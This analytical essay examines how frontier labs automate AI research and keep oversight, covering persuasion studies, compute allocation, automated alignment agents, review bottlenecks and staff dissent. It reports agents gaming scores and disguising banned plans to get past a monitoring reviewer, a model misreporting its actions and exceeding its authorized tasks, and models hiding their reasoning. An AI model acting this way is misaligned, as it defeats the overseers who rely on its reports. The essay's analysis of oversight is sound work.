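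When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of human writing, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote almost 300 words in less than a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

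Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Persuading a colleague

A researcher who asks for 64 chips has to persuade colleagues who can open the data, repeat the experiment and ask how many versions of a test the researcher ran. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, had little chance to check anything during a 14-minute chat, and they were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The total number of claims predicted how far they changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. If an agent in a lab won chips by making many claims of mixed accuracy, it would be wasting the chips.

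The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the policy (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But the better-informed participants were still members of the public, and few would have known the evidence as well as an AI researcher knows the results of an attention experiment.

The people in these studies also gave up very little. A donor could lose at most £1, while a specialist who agrees to write fast chip software for someone else's idea may lose months of work. The persuaders were also strangers, whereas colleagues remember whose earlier claims turned out to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts. It is also unclear how much an agent would gain by studying a particular colleague, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*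 (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes much difference.

A hurried executive may be more like those participants than like a colleague who has the data open. Suppose 10% of an agent's claims are false and a reviewer has time to check four of them. On average, about 0.8 false claims will go unchecked in a proposal with 12 claims, and about 3.3 in one with 37. A lab could limit the length of proposals, or require each claim to link to the experiment behind it.

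Nobody appears to have tested AI persuasion on decisions like these. A useful experiment would have agents and researchers argue for the same proposals, some of which are known to work. The better persuader for the lab would win more support for the good proposals but no more for the bad ones.

### Forecasting which experiments will work

A manager who could predict results would waste less compute and need to rely less on persuasive proposals. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 1,585 pairs, standard models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up papers. According to the paper, this is due to how people normally use the models, and better methods could bring out the ability.

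Later work supports that view. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that models in some earlier studies chose the better idea more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results so that even small models could learn to predict which idea would do better.

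The most relevant evidence for a lab comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used more than 2,600 records of real experiments on pretraining, post-training and running models. A model ranked new ideas better when it could draw on findings from earlier experiments in the same setting. Its Spearman's correlation rose by 0.27, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a ranking unrelated to the results. In a test with 13 models, access to these findings could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

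The better forecasts also led to better choices. Agents proposed changes over several rounds and could try only a fixed number of them. The best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with knowledge from the same setting and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings. A lab that keeps good records, including records of its failures, would therefore have an advantage in choosing experiments.

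But the experiments were small. They used about 171,000 H100 hours in total, an average of about 66 each, or roughly eight chips running for eight hours. Labs already run tests of that size without much argument. The hardest choices are about research bets as big as o1, and a lab has very few past results of that kind to learn from.

### Whether a model could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic used a more general judgement from its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had reached the company's limit on automated research. The model stayed below the limit if most of the employees surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Anthropic released the model under the same level of safeguards as before, which the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called a "non-trivial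 decision".

The survey mattered even more for the next model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next level of research autonomy, and the company went ahead based on what employees said. A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement, since the outcome would be the same even if a quarter of the staff thought a model could do the job. Both models are also several releases old.

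A yes-or-no answer about the whole job doesn't show which part the model couldn't do. An employee might say no because the model loses track of long projects, chooses dull experiments, or can't work out what a colleague needs to know. Anthropic would learn more by asking each employee which task they last had to take back from the model, and why.

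## How a lab could reorganize research around AI systems

A lab could change how it does research so that much of the junior researcher's job disappears, including a lot of the asking, explaining and persuading that agents still do unevenly. Anthropic assumed the lab would keep that job when it asked its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

### Two designs

In the first design, agents join the existing human teams. An agent that wants 64 chips for a sparse attention test writes to the technical lead, answers questions about how carefully it tuned the standard model, and warns a colleague that her job will start late. It needs most of a human researcher's social skills, because people still control the chips and hold much of the knowledge. The lab can adopt this design immediately, and colleagues who see the agent's work every day may notice its mistakes. But the agent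 has to wait for people to make decisions. If it needs four decisions in sequence and each takes half a day, the project takes at least two days however fast the agent works.

In the second design, the lab rebuilds the research process around written specifications, shared records, automatic tests and rules for allocating chips, so that agents rarely have to ask anyone. OpenAI seems to be aiming for something like this. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that Jakub Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" and that the company wants a full system of many agents by 2028.

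| Kind of work | Agents join human teams | The lab rebuilds the process |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing compute | The agent asks a lead for chips | Ideas that score well get more chips under a fixed rule, but people set the rule and the total |
| Winning support | The agent argues its case to colleagues | A fixed test replaces most of the argument, but people may argue about the test |
| Setting direction | A person gives the agent a goal | People choose the goals and also have to turn them into scores |
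| Coordinating teams | The agent works out whom to tell | Automatic tests find many of the clashes, if somebody has written the right tests |

### From a proposal to a human report

Suppose an agent in a rebuilt lab proposes the new sparse attention mechanism. The process could go like this:

1. The agent writes a specification. It describes the change, predicts which score will improve and by how much, and lists the other parts of the model that the change affects.
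2. The agent searches the shared record for earlier attempts, including failures. If another agent tried the idea last month and failed, the new proposal has to explain what is different.
3. The lab's software locks the specification, so the agent can't change its prediction after seeing the result. A second agent checks that the code does what the specification describes.
4. The agent runs a small experiment with a fixed budget. A separate program scores it and records the result, good or bad.
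5. An allocation rule compares the idea with others at the same stage and gives the best ones a larger budget.
6. The software tests the surviving changes together. If the combination does worse than expected, it repeats the test with one change left out at a time.
7. People receive a short report with the results, the number of versions the agent tried, any clashes, and the decision they have to make.

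This would make some forms of persuasion much less useful. A technical lead would no longer have to ask how many versions of a test a researcher had run, because the answer would already be in the record. The check in step 3 would also catch an agent that promised to add some code and then didn't, as happened in CooperBench.

The process could also help when nobody knows whom to tell. In a rebuilt lab, the researcher who noticed that sparse attention did worse on packed documents could add a test for this to the attention code. When the data team later packed more documents together, the software would run that test automatically and show the problem. But this would work only if the researcher thought such a minor weakness was worth testing for.

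Such complete records are easier to keep for agents than for people. Chan and colleagues point out that agents log their work extensively and that a company can monitor them continuously, which wouldn't be practical or socially acceptable with human staff.

### Successive halving

The allocation rule in step 5 could be successive halving. The lab tests many ideas with a small amount of compute each, keeps the better half, doubles the compute for each remaining idea, and repeats. For example, a lab with 64 ideas could start by giving each idea one GPU-day, which is one AI chip running for a day.

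| Round | Ideas | GPU-days for each idea | GPU-days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| **Total** | | | **384** |

Testing all 64 ideas for 32 GPU-days each would take 2,048 GPU-days, more than five times as much compute as the six rounds. With 64 chips, and jobs that split evenly across them, the six rounds would take six days, compared with 32 days for testing every idea in full. If the lab can continue each surviving experiment from its last checkpoint instead of restarting it, the six rounds would take only 224 GPU-days.

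The rule removes nearly all the work of dividing compute within this group of ideas. Nobody has to ask for another 16 GPU-days or explain to a colleague why her experiment has to stop. People still have to decide how many chips the whole group gets, which 64 ideas to include, and what score to use.

The rule works only if ideas rank in roughly the same order in small tests as in large ones. Suppose one idea would be the best at 32 GPU-days but ranks 40th at one GPU-day. The lab keeps the top 32, so it drops that idea in the first round and never learns what it missed. Sparse attention could easily be that idea, because it saves the most compute on long texts and a one-GPU-day test would probably use short ones.

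Starting with a bigger test might help. If every idea gets two GPU-days at first, and the lab stops when four ideas have had 32 each, the total is 640 GPU-days. But this keeps the best idea only if it ranks in the top half after two GPU-days, and the lab doesn't know in advance whether it will.

The lab could also set aside 128 GPU-days to test four of the rejected ideas at 32 GPU-days each. This would bring the total to 512 GPU-days, a quarter of the compute needed to test everything. If the best idea is among the 32 that failed the first round, picking four of them at random has a one-in-eight chance of including it. A person or agent with good research taste might include it half the time. That judgement would be useful, but everyone with a rejected idea would have a reason to lobby for one of the four places. Successive halving would have moved the work of winning support to these exceptions,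 where there is the least evidence to settle disagreements.

Agents might also learn to propose ideas that do well in the first round, such as a change that makes a model learn faster at the start but stop improving sooner. To avoid this, the lab would need to check regularly whether its small tests still predict the results of large ones, and spend some compute on ideas the rule rejected.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

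Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a process much like the one above. They chose ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train these failures out of small open-weight models.

Four agents first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five others then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper that it couldn't change later. A monitoring agent had to approve the code. Every method got the same amount of training, about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then posted its score and code to a forum where the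 others could build on them.

The scoring formula settled a question that people in a lab might argue about for days. For each test, it measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1 closes 25% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. Suppose one method closes 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, while a second method closes 30% on both. The first has the higher ordinary average, 34% to 30%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 30% to 16%, because a very low result on one test pulls the geometric mean down further. In human post-training, the people responsible for the two tests might each defend the version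 that did better on theirs. Here, Chen and colleagues had decided how to trade off the tests before the agents started.

On a test the agents never saw, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and so included some luck. But quick attempts are part of what makes this design attractive. At half an hour each, all 1,601 methods in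 the study would need only about 33 GPU-days of training.

In another comparison, 30 runs began with a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them which method to try first. But people had already chosen the ten failures and the tests, which is probably harder than choosing a method, so the result doesn't show that the agents could set a lab's direction.

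The agents had almost nothing to negotiate, because they all had the same goal and the same budget, and none of them had to convince the others before running an experiment. They still did better when they shared what they knew. In work on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when they couldn't read each other's results on the forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so these differences could be partly chance. If they are real, the lab still needed coordination, but had moved it to the forum and the survey.

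Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, much like a researcher who runs a test five times and shows colleagues only the best graph. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

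The process also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

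Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would take much longer. They suggest research into which short, low-compute tests can predict the results of long, high-compute ones. A lab using successive halving would need the same information to avoid dropping the idea that ranked 40th.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

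Neither company has published evidence that it runs all its research this way. Both have published self-reported figures on how much of their research is now done by agents.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the company's R&D Automation Index. The index rates research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June:

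| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the directing and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
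| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at level 3 or above for more than 90%, and at level 5 for none of the work measured.

Under these definitions, a person coordinates the parts of the task at level 3. At level 4, the AI system takes over much of that coordination, but a person still makes the request and approves the result, so people still choose the direction.

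Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Such records probably miss a lot of persuasion, since some of it happens in person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work by AI. Epoch AI argues that a list of tasks based on human work could miss progress that AI systems make in a completely different way. This problem matters especially for a rebuilt lab.

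Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, far too many for people to follow. Software has taken over nearly all the routine reading of their records, at least in this part of the company. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. Another reads the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

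The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Eight hours of running time count as one workday, even if the agent spends them on a bad idea. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

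The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. A plan takes few words, so output measures its importance as poorly as hours do. But the finding fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the company's priorities and choose which results to pursue.

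Agents seem to have reduced communication between teams. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, apparently without moving them to another human-run channel. Attendance also fell at office hours where several teams helped colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions. This probably saved everyone time, but it may also have ended some useful conversations, like those Google's researchers have in the kitchen, where people hear about work they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

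Labs still have to divide compute. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, as one would expect in a lab with more ideas than it can test.

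On November 5, METR, which is outside the labs, published a newer estimate based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably much of the reason. METR cautioned that the speedup might not apply to "messy" tasks. Anthropic redacted details that would have helped others check the estimate.

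Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Agents are getting better at small decisions about research direction. gentic.news, summarizing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports a test in which models suggested the next step in a research session. The best model's suggestion beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agents' ability to choose whole projects is much harder to test, because a lab starts few large ones.

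### What happens to human review

When work speeds up, people can struggle to check it all. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. The problem could then get much worse, because even at the lower figure, each person would have to keep track of work that would now occupy 100.

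The most detailed evidence comes from an ordinary, mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, that each engineer completed. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

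By April 2026, the company had roughly reached its target. AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Their total number was 3.1 times the early-2025 level, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The review process changed in three ways:

- The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.
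- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

People still reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. If the first and last shares apply to these two totals, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number nobody reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

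The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss faults nobody noticed and code that would be hard to change later. In a frontier lab, it might take months for anyone to undo a change that caused one of the silent bugs Pachocki described.

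*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence from AI research too. It examined public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the code. The rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents, though their code was already less likely to be reviewed before they used agents, at only about 50% in early 2024.

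Code review is partly coordination, because a colleague learns what has changed, and partly a way to win support, because that colleague has to agree. The company moved much of the checking to software. Somebody still needed to understand the code, but people seem to have been doing less of that work for each change.

### Whether labs are adapting too slowly

The company's experience supports the argument that institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. Its chief technology officer set the target in June, but output per developer doubled only after about nine months of using the tools. By then, the company had rebuilt its review process around automation. He and his colleagues compare this to what happened when businesses bought computers between the 1970s and 1990s. The computers raised productivity only when firms also reorganized their work.

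Earlier technologies give a reason to expect that AI systems will change how labs organize research. Factories divided craftsmen's work into small repeatable steps instead of replacing each craftsman with a machine, and they then needed new methods of management and quality control. A lab that only gives each researcher ten agents may be making a mistake that factories avoided. Suppose the agents finish their experiments on Monday evening, but the team decides what to run next at a meeting on Friday. A better model that finished on Monday morning wouldn't speed up the project. The lab would gain more by letting the agents start the next round themselves.

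The objection to rebuilding the whole lab this way is that specifications and automatic tests suit only measurable goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The lab would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't.

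The same thing could happen in research on capabilities. If SemiAnalysis is right that Meta lacked the tests to expose the flaw in Llama 4's chunked attention, an automated process without those tests would probably have approved the design too, and done so faster. A sceptical colleague might have asked about long texts even though no specification required it, but such questions are part of the slow, argumentative work that a reorganized lab tries to avoid.

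Both sides could be right about different parts of a lab. Reducing sycophancy on a fixed set of tests needs very little discussion once people have agreed on the tests, so waiting for a weekly meeting wastes time. But people deciding what a model's character should be may discover what they want only by disagreeing about examples, and choosing a formula too early would end that discussion before they had found out.

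A lab could find out how far to go by testing its rules on old projects. It would apply successive halving to the early results of ideas that later succeeded or failed, and see which ideas survived. Many small improvements to training methods would probably pass. OpenAI's reasoning project might not, because its early results were weak for years. The test would not show how well the rules handle ideas that managers rejected at the start, since the lab has no later results for those.

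## Who approves and who objects when AI systems do the research

A lab that let software allocate its chips and test its changes would still need agreement from people outside the research process. Directors approve the money for a large training run, and reviewers clear the finished model. Investors supply capital, auditors check what the company claims, and governments can ask questions or set conditions. Better AI could do much of their preparation, but part of their job is to be accountable for the result.

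### Which decisions need a person

The law requires some of these approvers to be human. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. That rule now covers Anthropic, which joined the Nasdaq on November 19, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Neither rule deals with training runs, so an AI system could write the whole case for a billion-dollar run and the directors could approve it in five minutes.

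Other decisions need a person because somebody has to be accountable. If a model does serious harm, shareholders can remove the directors and Congress can question the chief executive. An AI system has no job or money to lose. But accountability means little if the person had no time to understand the decision, and a signature on a form doesn't show whether they did. A reviewer with 160 hours a year for new models could spend 40 hours on each if the lab made four a year, but only four hours on each if automated research raised that to 40.

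| Decision | Why a person makes it | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding a large training run | Directors must be people and answer to shareholders | Estimate the cost and the likely result |
| Certifying a public company's accounts | The law names two officers | Prepare and check the accounts |
| Clearing a model for release | Somebody has to answer for harm | Run the tests and draft the case |
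| Investing in the lab | The owners of the money choose to, but could delegate it | Nearly all of it |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Officials answer to courts and voters | Test the model and report problems |

For now, labs mostly write their own rules for approving a model. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level.

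The framework led OpenAI to slow work on its Astra model in August 2026, because the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. It may well have needed revision, and OpenAI later put Astra in the Critical category, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to avoid that label. Still, a company that can rewrite a limit while its own model approaches it is a weaker check than an outside authority would be.

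### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

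NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model was less likely than before to give up when a task became hard. An executive who wanted to release the model could have argued that this improvement made up for the other problems, so somebody had to weigh it against them.

Press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and don't name the person or committee responsible. Jain's public explanation suggests that the safety systems team had a lot of influence, but at frontier companies more senior people normally make the final decision. Researchers supplied the evidence by flagging the behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Nothing published shows whether the researchers could have stopped the release if executives had disagreed.

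In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it said was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. On November 17, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The shelved model had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training for its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

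ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI had refused to release a model that exceeded its instructions, then seven weeks later released one that it rated as more useful for building AI. The two decisions are consistent if the new model follows its instructions better, but OpenAI made both judgments itself.

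Shelving a release also doesn't settle how a lab uses the model internally. This matters a great deal for automated research, because a model can help build its successor even if no customer uses it.

### What staff can refuse to do

Executives in a human lab depend on staff who can decline to work on a project, resign, or tell outsiders what is happening, as Jan Leike did after OpenAI kept the Superalignment team short of compute. Persuading staff takes time, but it also makes executives explain the plan to people who may see something wrong with it.

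OpenAI's plan for an adult chatbot may be an example of staff objections helping to change a company's decision. Some employees questioned whether the plan fitted the company's mission, one senior employee reportedly resigned, and investors were also worried. OpenAI then dropped the plan, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*. Because staff and investors objected at the same time, outsiders can't tell which group's objections led to the decision.

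In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also warned the public together in an open letter, which six of them signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight of the companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", The Hill reported. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so, and they asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks.

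The 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was much larger, with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when it appeared on July 28. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that a day later the total had reached 1,224 and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

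The letter is weaker evidence of dissent than its number of signatures suggests, because the labs' own leaders were among the signatories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did two of his cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone, so the letter did not commit anyone to refusing work.

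Even so, many signatories were cautious about giving their names. A copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Although chief executives had signed the letter, 24% of signatories were anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. Some of the 267 may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their managers. But if about a quarter of people withhold their names even when they agree with their boss, a lab shouldn't assume that employees who stay silent agree with it.

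In November, Mills (2026) reported stronger objections in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

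These sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 1,000. But Amodei confirmed some of the reporting a few days later, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The warning also reached Representative Greg Casar, who has power over the labs as a member of Congress. He said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

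By then, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had caused the delay. Staff concerns may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show that they did.

### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about what would happen when AI could do much of their work (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They had invited 182 people. They recruited seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional connections and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. Those who agreed to spend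 an hour on this subject probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the detailed results, only ten of the 20 people with a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company. Even with those six added, the total is only 16. The abstract's wording is broader, so its count may also include people who expected labs to sell a weaker version and keep the best one.

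In 12 interviews, participants said that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they mentioned scarce compute. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But participants in ten interviews thought that labs would have to release their models to keep revenue and investment coming in. A start-up founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

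By late 2026, both sides were partly right. OpenAI has sold a model it rates High for self-improvement, while Mills' sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic both had far more powerful models they hadn't released.

The abstract also lists concentrated power among the concerns that participants raised most often, but in the detailed results it appears in only six interviews, compared with 17 for the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. These counts are rough because Field developed the categories alone. One former frontier-lab researcher worried that the first group to automate research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. This concern fits well with the expectation that companies will keep their best systems for internal use. Few people outside a company would then know what its best system can do, and if the system also did the research,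 few employees would need to know.

### What a lab loses with fewer people

A lab with fewer people would have fewer delays and fewer private agendas. Nobody would hold up a release until it included something from their own department. Some objections that staff present as safety concerns may be attempts to protect a project, and those would disappear too.

The lab would also have fewer people judging its plans independently. Suppose executives plan something dangerous, and each person who works on it has a 5% chance of objecting loudly enough to stop it. If 20 people work on it and judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 64%. With two people, it is about 10%. Real colleagues influence each other, so 64% is probably too high, but the difference between 20 people and two would still be large.

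Giving more people a veto also stops more sound plans. If each person has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a sound plan, a group of 20 will stop about 18% of them, and a group of two about 2%. A lab that makes hundreds of small decisions a month should probably give very few people a veto over most of them. The larger group is worth the delays for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

AI systems could object as well, and a lab might train them to. But if all 20 workers were copies of one model that reacted the same way, the chance of an objection would be 5% instead of 64%. The company could also retrain a model that objected too often. A model's reports about itself are also doubtful, since Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it.

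People also carry knowledge out of the company, to new employers, journalists and legislators. Dwarkesh Patel expects the shareholders of a fully automated firm to know far less than its managers. With few human staff at the firm, shareholders and officials would have hardly anyone to ask.

### Evaluators, audits and disclosure

Outsiders could replace part of this check if labs give them access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The institute also examined how well people can monitor what the model is doing.

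An embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, would see more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Altman agreed with the essay within hours. By mid-November OpenAI had what the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". The qualifier matters because evaluators can judge only what they can see. They may also be unable to publish all of it, as when Anthropic redacted details from METR's November estimate.

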